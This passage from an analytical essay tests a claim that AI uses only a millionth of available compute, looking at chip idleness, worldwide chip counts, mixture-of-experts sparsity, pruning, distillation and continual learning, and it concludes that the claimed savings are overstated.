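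An MFU of 11% is possible with every chip busy, but the figure could also include idle periods. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to researchers using many GPUs at once and then pausing to study the results. If xAI's figure includes such pauses and failed runs, it isn't far below the 14% that Reflection's Beam run averaged once lost time is counted. If it covers only steady training, it is about half of Beam's 21%. Either way, xAI could have gained at most a factor of nine from higher utilisation, and more realistically a factor of about four by matching its best competitors.

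Midha says in the interview that Google treated it as an outage when only 95% of the chips in a data centre were in use, and that most single-tenant clusters have lower utilisation. He puts the best MFU today at 60–70%, which is higher than any of the training results in the earlier table. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* reports AMP's estimate that 30–40% of the compute in independent AI laboratories is idle. AMP makes its money by pooling capacity, so, like Cast AI, it has a commercial interest in high estimates of idleness. Even so, by its estimate, using all the idle compute would increase the compute in use by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.7.

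SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, also rented out capacity that xAI didn't need, leasing the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the data centre has more than 220,000 GPUs and suggests that xAI's chatbot, Grok, may not have had enough users to fill it. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026), which cites SpaceX's prospectus.

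### Who uses the rest of the world's AI chips?

Epoch AI counts different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). By this measure, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An earlier count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was 15 million and included chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

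Not all of these chips were running, because it takes time to install a chip after its sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The other 4 to 8 million were idle, but only until they were installed in a data centre.

Later in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

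| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million chips, or 22% to 30% of those in operation. All five companies together had about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%.

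Epoch AI found that other people were using most of the chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's own models for business customers. Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram. Smaller developers train language models, cloud companies run models whose weights anyone can download, and others use AI chips for video, biology and robotics. The Huxiu article misreads Epoch AI as showing that most AI chips are idle because laboratories are buying them much faster than they can use them and hoarding the rest.

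Epoch AI estimates who has the chips, but not how busy they are. Prices give some indirect evidence of that. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be strange if cloud companies had millions of unrented chips. But customers can rent chips and barely use them, as many in Cast AI's sample seem to do, which makes chips scarcer for everyone else.

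So how much could idleness account for worldwide? Suppose the five developers leave 40% of their capacity idle, the top of AMP's range, and everyone else is as wasteful as Cast AI's average customer. With 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in operation, that leaves:

- leading developers: 6.1 million × 60% = 3.7 million in use
- everyone else: 9.9 million × 5% = 0.5 million in use
- chips awaiting installation: none of the remaining 4 million in use

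About 4.2 million of 20 million chips would be in use, or 21%. Using every chip would increase the total in use by a factor of 4.8. If only 12 million were in operation, the factor would be 5.0. The true factor is probably smaller, because Google's cloud customers and Meta's recommendation systems are counted here as using their chips only 5% of the time.

### Multiplying the worst figures

Chips in use are often slow too, and the two losses multiply. An H100 generating text for one person at a time uses only about 0.34% of its peak. If a company kept its chips idle 95% of the time and ran them this way for the rest, it would use

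5% × 0.34% = 0.017%

of its peak arithmetic, or about one part in 5,900. That is still 170 times short of a millionth. Dividing by the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit one would bring it to one part in 11,800.

Some companies may be this wasteful, especially if they reserve a whole GPU for a model that few people use, but the figure is a poor description of AI in general. In the earlier example, serving 64 users together raised the share of peak to 7%, and a company that did so 5% of the time would use one part in 290 of peak. The multiplication also assumes that Cast AI's 5% is a share of time. If it already reflects how fast the chips work, multiplying it by 0.34% counts part of the loss twice.

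If every active chip ran at 0.34% of its peak speed, the world would use a millionth of its peak AI arithmetic with only about 5,900 of the 20 million H100-equivalents active at once. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3 alone, and ran them at more than a hundred times that speed.

### One training run against the world's chips

The fraction used is much smaller if "available" means all the AI chips on Earth and "used" means one project. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 13 times as large as Llama 3's. At their 16-bit peak, 20 million H100s could perform 6.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, 1,250 times as many as that training run. Using the 8-bit peak, as Epoch AI does to define its unit, doubles the ratio to 2,500.

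Both inputs have grown since 2025. Epoch AI expected the world's AI compute to roughly triple in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. It also puts the growth of the largest training runs at four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. The table shows what happens if we update one input or both:

| World's AI chips | Training run | Peak | Run as a share of one year's capacity |
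|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16-bit | 1/1,250 |
| 20 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8-bit | 1/2,500 |
| 60 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8-bit | 1/7,500 |
| 60 million | 2.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8-bit | 1/1,700 |

Updating only the number of chips makes the run look very small. Updating the run as well gives a smaller ratio than in the second row, because the largest runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips.

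A smaller model gives a ratio closer to a million. Beam's main training run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 1/380,000 of what 20 million H100-equivalents could do in a year. A run a little over a third of that size would use almost exactly a millionth. So for some models, training did take a millionth of the available compute. This is hardly evidence of waste, since other people were using the rest of the capacity. Reflection would have had to buy or rent nearly every AI chip in the world to use it.

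### Phones and personal computers

Epoch AI counts chips intended for data centres, and its Nvidia figures leave out gaming GPUs. Someone could argue that the world's billions of phones and home computers are available too.

Suppose, very generously, that each of the world's 8 billion people owned a phone capable of 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly what makers advertise for the best recent phones. Together the phones would equal about 160 million H100s. If one person in ten also owned a gaming computer a fifth as fast as an H100, that would add another 160 million. Adding all these devices to the 20 million H100-equivalents would multiply total capacity by 17. Real phones and computers are much slower on average, so the true multiple must be well below 17.

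Even with this extra hardware, and with all the AI chips used as badly as in the worst case above, AI would use one part in 100,000 of the available compute. To reach a millionth, the phones and computers would have to be about ten times more powerful than in this already unrealistic example.

Adding up the peak speeds also assumes that the devices could do the same work as a data centre, but they mostly can't for large models. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes in its 4-bit format, as much as the memory of 130 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Splitting it across them would mean passing every token from phone to phone over the internet. Phones can run small models by themselves, and they could generate answers for a small model's reinforcement learning, because each answer is a separate job.

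Training needs even more communication. In Korthikanti and colleagues' test on a model the size of GPT-3, a training step took 13.75 seconds. The corrections to 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need 7.8 hours to send them. The machines could train separately for 500 steps before combining their results, but at the same pace those steps would take only 1.9 hours, so uploading would still take longer than training. Compressing the corrections would help if the model still learned as well.

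SpaceX had trouble even with professional equipment. It planned to train its most advanced models across Colossus 1 and two other sites, but Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reports that network delays and mismatched chips got in the way. 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, adds from Bloomberg's account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the other sites were more than 10 miles away and Colossus 1 had ageing network equipment. It also had several generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster ones had to wait for the slower ones. SpaceX did not comment. The distance alone may not have been decisive, since the three sites might well have worked together with newer equipment and matching chips. But a network of home computers would have slower links, more varied hardware and owners who switch their machines off at night.

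## How few of a model's parameters could produce an answer?

Idle and slow chips explain only a small part of a factor of a million. The rest would have to come from avoidable arithmetic, and Trask expects sparsity to provide most of that saving. He thinks it can cut the compute of a model like DeepSeek's by another factor of 4,000 to 39 million. Experiments on today's sparse designs suggest that less than another threefold cut is possible without making the model worse. Even a 4,000-fold cut would leave DeepSeek-V3 with fewer parameters per token than it now uses just to choose its experts.

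### How a mixture of experts works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and a mixture of experts splits these networks up.

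The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a typical example. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and its lists are 7,168 numbers long, a length that engineers call the model's width. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks. Each of the other 58 has 256 small networks, called experts, plus a shared expert that works on every token. Such a layer handles a token as follows:

1. A router compares the token's list with a stored list for each of the 256 experts and gives every expert a score.
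2. The layer sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores and to the shared expert.
3. Each of these nine experts processes the token's list.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

The shared expert can learn what nearly every token needs, so that the others don't each have to learn it again.

The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer. If the selection were random, an answer of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts at some point. It isn't random, so the true share is probably lower. A whole answer may still use much of the model, even though sparsity reduces the compute needed for each token.

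*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that a router may keep choosing the same few experts, so that the others hardly learn anything. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on an adjustable bonus added to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their results get.

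Load balancing discourages experts from specialising in rarely needed subjects. An expert that knew only Ottoman history would receive too few tokens, so its bonus would rise until it also received tokens about other things.

### How sparse are the leading models?

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, or one in 18. Trask credits DeepSeek with a saving of 25 to 50 times, which exceeds this ratio. *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describe newer open models that use a smaller share of their parameters per token, but the model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) does not. Kimi (2026) says its K3 model uses 16 of 896 experts, and its model card also lists two shared experts.

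| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 2026 | 748 billion | 16 billion | 47 |
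| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading | 2026 | 748 billion | 8 billion | 94 |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |

Developers have often used sparsity to build larger models instead of models that need less compute. Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3.

In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, most tokens of a prompt skip much of the work in the upper half of the layers, which is why the model has two active parameter counts. DeepSeek reports that, before the final stages of training, the model roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a quarter of the active parameters. The company attributes part of the gain to better training data, so sparsity doesn't explain all of it.

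### How much does sparsity save at equal quality?

The last column of the table overstates the saving. A dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would need far fewer than 671 billion parameters, because it would use all of them on every token. A fair test compares the compute that sparse and dense models need to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, ran this test for Ant Group's Ling models, training more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they kept the compute per token fixed and added experts, so that the share of experts used for each token fell from 100% to 0.8%. The sparsest model had the lowest loss at every compute budget. Making the experts smaller also lowered the loss until their inner layer was about a sixth as wide as the model, but shrinking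 them further raised it.

They then trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.855 billion of them active, and a dense one with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Its ratio of total to active parameters was 20, which overstated the compute saving almost threefold.

Tian and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results. For a training run of 10²² FLOP with experts of about the best size, it simplifies to

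saving over a dense model ≈ 1 ÷ (*A* + 0.0163)^0.65

where *A* is the share of experts in use. The formula gives these values:

| Share of experts in use | Saving over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 times |
| 12.5% | 3.6 times |
| 6.25% | 5.2 times |
| 3.1% | 7.2 times |
| 1.6% | 9.3 times |
| 0.8% | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 14 times |
| Limit as the share approaches zero | 14.5 times |

Halving *A* from 25% to 12.5% saves a factor of 1.5, but halving it from 1.6% to 0.8% saves a factor of only 1.2. Below about 1.6%, *A* is smaller than the constant 0.0163, and extra sparsity saves less and less.

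The saving also grows with the size of the training run. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.5% of its experts, counting the shared one. At its training budget, the formula gives a saving of roughly 10 to 12 times over a dense model, and this would grow by less than another factor of three even if the share of experts used fell to zero. The formula was fitted to runs with thousands of times less compute, so this is a long extrapolation. Tian and colleagues also took the flattening shape of the curve from earlier work and used their data to find where it bends. They never saw the loss stop falling. The limit on the saving could therefore be wrong by a fair amount, but Trask's lowest estimate can be right only if the limit is wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

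*Kimi K2* allows a rough check that doesn't assume any limit. The Kimi team trained small models that all used eight experts per token, plus a shared one, and varied the number of experts to choose from. Choosing from 48 times as many experts as the model used cut the compute needed to reach a fixed loss by a factor of 1.69 compared with choosing from 8 times as many, 1.39 compared with 16 times and 1.15 compared with 32 times. Each doubling of the number of experts therefore cut compute by a factor of about 1.2. If this continued, cutting compute by another factor of 4,000 would take about 41 doublings, and Kimi K2 would need hundreds of trillions of experts per layer instead of 384. The team stopped at 48 times because a sparser model would have needed more complex infrastructure.

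Apple's *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result by fixing the training compute and varying the models' size and sparsity. Sparser models always had a lower loss when there was no limit on size. But when the total number of parameters was fixed, there was a best level of sparsity, and going beyond it raised the loss in models that were small for their compute budget. A developer short of memory therefore can't keep lowering the loss by using a smaller share of the same model's parameters.

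### Tiny experts and memory lookups

Trask proposes going from sections to books to pages, which in a model would mean dividing the experts into much smaller ones. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that does this, PEER (He, 2024), which picks from more than a million tiny experts.

At DeepSeek-V3's width, scoring a million experts one at a time would take 7.2 billion parameters in every layer. PEER avoids this by splitting the token's query in two and comparing each half with its own set of about 1,000 stored lists of numbers, each half the usual length. Each pairing of a list from one set with a list from the other stands for one expert, so about 2,000 short comparisons cover a million experts. At the same width, that would take 7.2 million parameters per layer. Memory layers, which researchers at Meta scaled up in the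 same year, use this kind of search to find stored lists of numbers instead of small networks.

A more recent design does without the search. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, which uses the last few tokens as an address in a huge table. The model fetches the entry at that address and weights it according to the context. Without such a table, a model may use several early layers to recognise a few tokens as one familiar name.

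Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model can be memory by fixing the total and active parameters and varying how the inactive ones were divided between experts and the table. The loss was lowest with 20–25% of the inactive parameters in the table. It rose when more were put there, and they conclude that "memory cannot replace computation" in such models. An Engram model with 27 billion parameters beat an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size and compute by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of reasoning. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard was probably larger because the lookups left more layers free for reasoning.

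DeepSeek has already put Engram into a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table holds 196 billion parameters, about 27% of the parameters the model leaves inactive when it writes a token, which is close to the best share in the experiments. The lookups improve the model for a given amount of compute, but it still uses 16 billion parameters to write each token.

### What would a 4,000-fold cut leave?

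Applied to DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, the two ends of Trask's range give

- 37 billion ÷ 4,000 = 9.25 million
- 37 billion ÷ 39 million = 949

The second number is too small for anything like the present design. The list that represents one token has 7,168 numbers, so 949 parameters couldn't multiply each of them even once.

Nine million is also very few. The sizes in DeepSeek's report show what the model now spends on each token:

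| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|
| One expert in one layer | 44 million |
| The routers in all 58 layers | 106 million |
| The output layer, which scores 128,000 possible next tokens | 0.9 billion |
| Everything except the experts that the routers choose | about 17 billion |

A single expert in a single layer is nearly five times over the budget. The last row matters most because, even if the chosen experts used no compute, the model's total would fall by a factor of only 2.2. Those experts account for about 20 billion of the 37 billion active parameters, and the rest is mainly attention, which processes every token whatever the topic.

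A developer aiming for nine million active parameters would make the model much narrower than this. But if it still scored 128,000 possible tokens, it could represent each token with at most 72 numbers, and that would leave no active parameters for attention, experts or routing. Choosing the next token in stages, first a group of words and then a word, could save some of those parameters. No design in these papers comes close to working at this scale, and a 4,000-fold cut would have to shrink the always-active part about as much as the experts.

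### Separable facts and shared skills

The experiments give some support to Trask's view that most knowledge is irrelevant to most questions, since adding inactive parameters kept lowering the loss in all of them. Engram's loss also fell steadily as its table grew, with no extra computation. A system can go further and keep facts in an outside database, but the model then has to read whatever is retrieved, and each retrieved token takes as much computation to read as any other.

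Recent models can do a lot with a fairly small active part. K2-Horizon, with 23 billion active parameters, was the best or second-best open model on most coding and agent benchmarks at its release, but it was further behind on expert-level science. DeepSeek reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks but not on scientific tasks that need specialist knowledge. This fits the idea that everyday skills need fewer of a model's parameters than broad factual knowledge does. However, K2-Horizon's 23 billion active parameters are about 2,500 times nine million.

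The main argument against extreme sparsity is that every answer also needs the cognitive core of language and reasoning. Trask accepts this, but some evidence suggests that the core is large. Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted text equally well. The models did about equally well on tests of world knowledge and common sense, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, where a model has to work out the answer from a passage. Abnar and colleagues also cite Jelassi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total number of parameters. Both results come from fairly small models, and more training might shrink the reading comprehension gap.

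A sparse model can make up for doing less work per token by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Abnar and colleagues found that this helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. But writing out the reasoning also uses compute, so a model that uses a tenth of the compute per token and writes ten times as many tokens saves none overall.

### Why fewer FLOP need not mean less time or money

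In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Amazon researchers looked for the best model design when a developer has a fixed number of chips instead of a fixed number of FLOP. They fitted a formula for the loss to models with up to 79 billion parameters and combined it with estimates of how fast real hardware would train each design. For a fixed number of FLOP, the best design was the sparsest they considered, which used one parameter in 67. They then looked for the best design that four servers with Nvidia's B200 chips could train in five days. Designs that used fewer than one parameter in 25 ran too slowly for the servers to perform the planned FLOP in time. The best design for those servers was less sparse, and its loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design trained on the same servers for the same time. Training runs with models of up to 250 billion parameters confirmed that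 the ranking of designs changes when hardware time replaces FLOP.

Communication is one reason. In DeepSeek-V3's training, sending tokens to their experts and back would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek hid most of this delay by moving data and computing at the same time, but it had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that communication overhead often sets a practical minimum for the share of experts a large model can use.

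Sparsity can also increase the memory a model needs, because inactive parameters still have to be stored. The sparse Ling model needed a seventh of the dense model's compute but 2.9 times as much space for its parameters. A router's choice of expert depends on calculations in the layers before it, so a chip can't fetch the expert from slow storage well in advance. Engram's table is easier to keep in cheaper, slower memory, because the tokens alone determine which entries to fetch. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory and lost less than 3% of the speed.

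Very sparse models also make batching much harder. An H100 has to use each 16-bit parameter for about 295 tokens every time it reads it from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to one in 32 of its routed experts, so a batch needs about 9,400 tokens for each expert to receive 295. DeepSeek generates text on groups of at least 320 GPUs, partly to gather enough requests. If each expert received 4,000 times fewer tokens from the same batch, the system would have to generate about 38 million answers at the same time to keep the GPUs equally busy.

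Without batching, an H100 would perform only 1 FLOP per byte read from memory instead of 295. Suppose a model kept the chip's arithmetic units fully busy, and a developer replaced it with one that needed 4,000 times fewer FLOP but didn't benefit from batching. The new model would generate text only about 14 times faster (4,000 ÷ 295). The gain would be larger if the old model had also been slowed by memory reads, and smaller if the chip couldn't read many small, scattered experts at full speed.

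## How much training could be avoided?

Most of the millionfold saving Trask estimates comes from sparsity. The rest comes from using smaller models, which he thinks could cut compute by a factor of 10 to 40, and from ending retraining, which he thinks could cut it by a factor of 3.5. Developers already have methods for both, but the evidence so far supports a factor closer to two for each.

### Pruning and distillation

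Pruning can remove single parameters or whole layers from a trained model. The damaged model then needs more training, which distillation makes more efficient. Ordinary training text shows a model only which token came next. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. After "She put the cat in the", a teacher might give 30% to "box", 20% to "carrier" and almost nothing to "moon". The student learns more from this than from the one word the writer chose.

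In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model to about 8 billion parameters. They retrained it on 94 billion tokens, one-fortieth as many as Nvidia had used for an earlier model of that size. The pruned model scored 63.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 54.7% for the earlier model and 66.6% for the original 15-billion-parameter model.

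That 40 matches the top of Trask's range, but it is a reduction in training tokens, whereas Trask's calculation uses 10 to 40 as a reduction in model size. The model shrank by only about half, so generating text with it takes about half as much compute. Even for training, 40 overstates the compute saving, because running the teacher adds about 2 × 15.6 billion FLOP per token to the student's 6 × 8.3 billion. This reduces the saving to roughly 25 times.

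Someone also has to train the parent model. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated that making a family of three models this way (15, 8 and 4 billion parameters) reduced total compute by a factor of only 1.8, because nearly all the remaining compute went on the largest one. More recent headline figures also leave out the compute used to train the parent. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) derived a family of models from a 12-billion-parameter parent with 360 times fewer tokens than training the family from scratch. *Star Elastic* (2026) produced models with 12, 23 and 30 billion parameters in a single run of 160 billion tokens.

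Ordinary training is a better use of compute than distillation when a developer needs only one small model and has no teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found this using students and teachers with up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation paid off when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and then only up to a certain amount of training. Given enough data, a student learned just as well without a teacher, and a better teacher sometimes produced a worse student.

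A laboratory can avoid training its own teacher model by using another laboratory's. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. This may have saved MiniMax a lot of compute, but only because Anthropic had already trained Claude.

Pruning has a similar limit. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half with several methods, and retrained the results on another 50 billion. The pruned models easily beat models of the same size trained from random parameters on only the 50 billion tokens. But small models trained from random parameters on all 250 billion tokens roughly matched those made by removing whole layers or channels. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this direct route also took about 40% less compute, because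 it didn't require training the large model. Deleting individual parameters gave the most accurate pruned model, but ordinary chips gain little speed from scattered zeros. When Xu and colleagues pruned 81% of the parameters, even the advantage over small models trained from random parameters on 50 billion tokens almost disappeared.

*Ministral 3* (2026) shows what a model loses as it shrinks. The French company Mistral pruned and distilled a 24-billion-parameter model in three steps, using 1 to 3 trillion training tokens where comparable models had used 15 to 36 trillion:

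| Parameters | MMLU | TriviaQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion (parent) | 81.0% | 79.3% | 55.8% |
| 14 billion | 79.4% | 74.9% | 67.6% |
| 8 billion | 76.1% | 68.1% | 62.6% |
| 3 billion | 70.7% | 59.2% | 60.1% |

The 14-billion-parameter model is 1.7 times smaller than its parent and nearly as good. The smallest model is eight times smaller than the parent and retains far fewer facts, but is still better at mathematics. All three models beat the parent at mathematics, so the training material probably improved too. The table therefore can't show how much mathematical skill survives pruning alone.

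Other models have lost much more. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a Llama model that Nvidia had halved by removing layers and then distilled on about 94 billion tokens. The smaller model kept 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% of its score on a programming test. It hadn't gone through the later stages of training that usually improve such skills, so a finished version might do better.

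### Lottery tickets

If a small network can do the work of a large one, training the large one seems wasteful. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large network with random starting parameters contains a small part that could learn the task just as well if trained alone. They called this part a winning ticket because it happened to start with good values.

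They found tickets in four steps:

1. Train the whole network.
2. Delete the parameters with the smallest values.
3. Reset the remaining parameters to their values from before training.
4. Train what is left.

In small image-recognition networks, tickets with 10–20% or less of the original's parameters matched its accuracy. Tickets given new random starting values learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, so the starting values mattered as well as the structure.

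But finding a ticket requires training the large network first. Finding the best tickets took several rounds of training, each followed by removing 20% of the remaining parameters. Reducing the network to 21% of its parameters takes seven rounds, because 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21. Even on chips that could skip every deleted parameter, those seven rounds would use about four times as much compute as training the original network once.

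Tickets are even harder to find in larger networks. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), researchers found them in transformers, the type of network behind language models, only by resetting the parameters to values they had reached after some training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that finding tickets before training remains impractical. More encouragingly, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a large enough random selection of a language model's parameters was sufficient for reinforcement learning. But those models had already been through their main training, the compute-intensive stage that tickets were supposed to avoid.

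### How much can a parameter store?

Researchers have measured how full the shelves in Trask's overbuilt library can get.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits each, and so contained 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allowed a sequence to be compressed to 200 bits, the model had memorised the other 504. As the number of sequences increased, the total amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

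Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter depend on the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, taught models facts about invented people and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits in small add-ons to an existing model, and treats this as a lower bound because the training was short.

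A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so a model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter is within a factor of 4.4 of the absolute limit. Allen-Zhu and Li's models still held 2 bits per parameter after the researchers shortened the parameters to 8 bits, within a factor of 4 of the limit. A model filled to capacity therefore can't be 10 to 40 times too large for what it has stored, at least in these number formats.

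However, real models may store far less than they could. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and reached 1 bit after 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by another factor of 20. So an excess of the size Trask describes is possible for rarer facts. Better data would fix much of this, since marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold.

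If developers had been steadily filling such empty space, newer models should know more than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Across 100 open models with known release dates, scores at a given size did not improve significantly over time, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. This suggests that reasoning is easier to fit into a small model than knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the models were full, because developers may have chosen to train for mathematics and code instead of obscure facts. In mixtures of experts, scores followed total parameters more closely than active ones, so a model can keep facts in parameters it rarely uses, but it still needs those parameters.

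### Updating a model without retraining it

Trask compares retraining to burning down a library to add a shelf. He mentions merging separately trained models as an alternative. The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so two networks can learn much the same thing but store it in different places. A method called Git Re-Basin reorders one network's units to line up with the other's, then averages the parameters. Trask calls this lossless, but its inventors demonstrated this on fairly small image-recognition networks. Merging also doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the two original networks.

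Continual learning means training an existing model further on new material. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is replay, which mixes old text in with the new. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that 5% old text was enough when a model moved from one English collection to another, and used 25% when it moved to German. With a suitable schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, replay matched full retraining on average and used much less compute.

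*TiC-LM* (2025) has the strongest result. It updated models with successive web collections, starting from May 2013. With replay, the updated model did better on almost every measure of the web text than a series of models retrained from scratch, and used 62% less compute, a factor of 2.6. Every method without replay caused significant forgetting. The best updates used a learning rate 30 times lower than the original training. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports a factor of two, and notes that in earlier work a network trained in stages ended up worse than one trained from scratch.

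Retrieval avoids forgetting altogether by keeping new facts outside the model. *DYNA* (2026) puts them in a graph of linked facts and never changes the model. This works for information like election results, but laboratories retrain mostly to get a more capable model, and retrieval can't supply a skill the model never learned.

### The cognitive core

Trask's hope of ending retraining depends on the cognitive core, an idea promoted by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy describes it as a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for capability. Ministral's 3-billion-parameter model is a modest step in this direction, because it retains less knowledge than its parent model but performs well at mathematics.

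A core of that size would need very little compute for its final training run. Training 3 billion parameters on Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens takes 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 135 times less than Llama 3 took. If the core needed a large teacher, the developer would also have to count the compute used to train the teacher, as Mistral's experience suggests.

For inference, however, the idea of a core undermines Trask's larger estimate. Every answer needs the core, so a 3-billion-parameter core uses at least 3 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, only 12 times as many. Trask's lowest estimates for sparsity and smaller models multiply to a 40,000-fold saving, which would cut DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion to less than a million. Karpathy's figure is a guess about something nobody has built, but it would have to be thousands of times too high to be compatible with Trask's estimate.

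### How laboratories divide their compute

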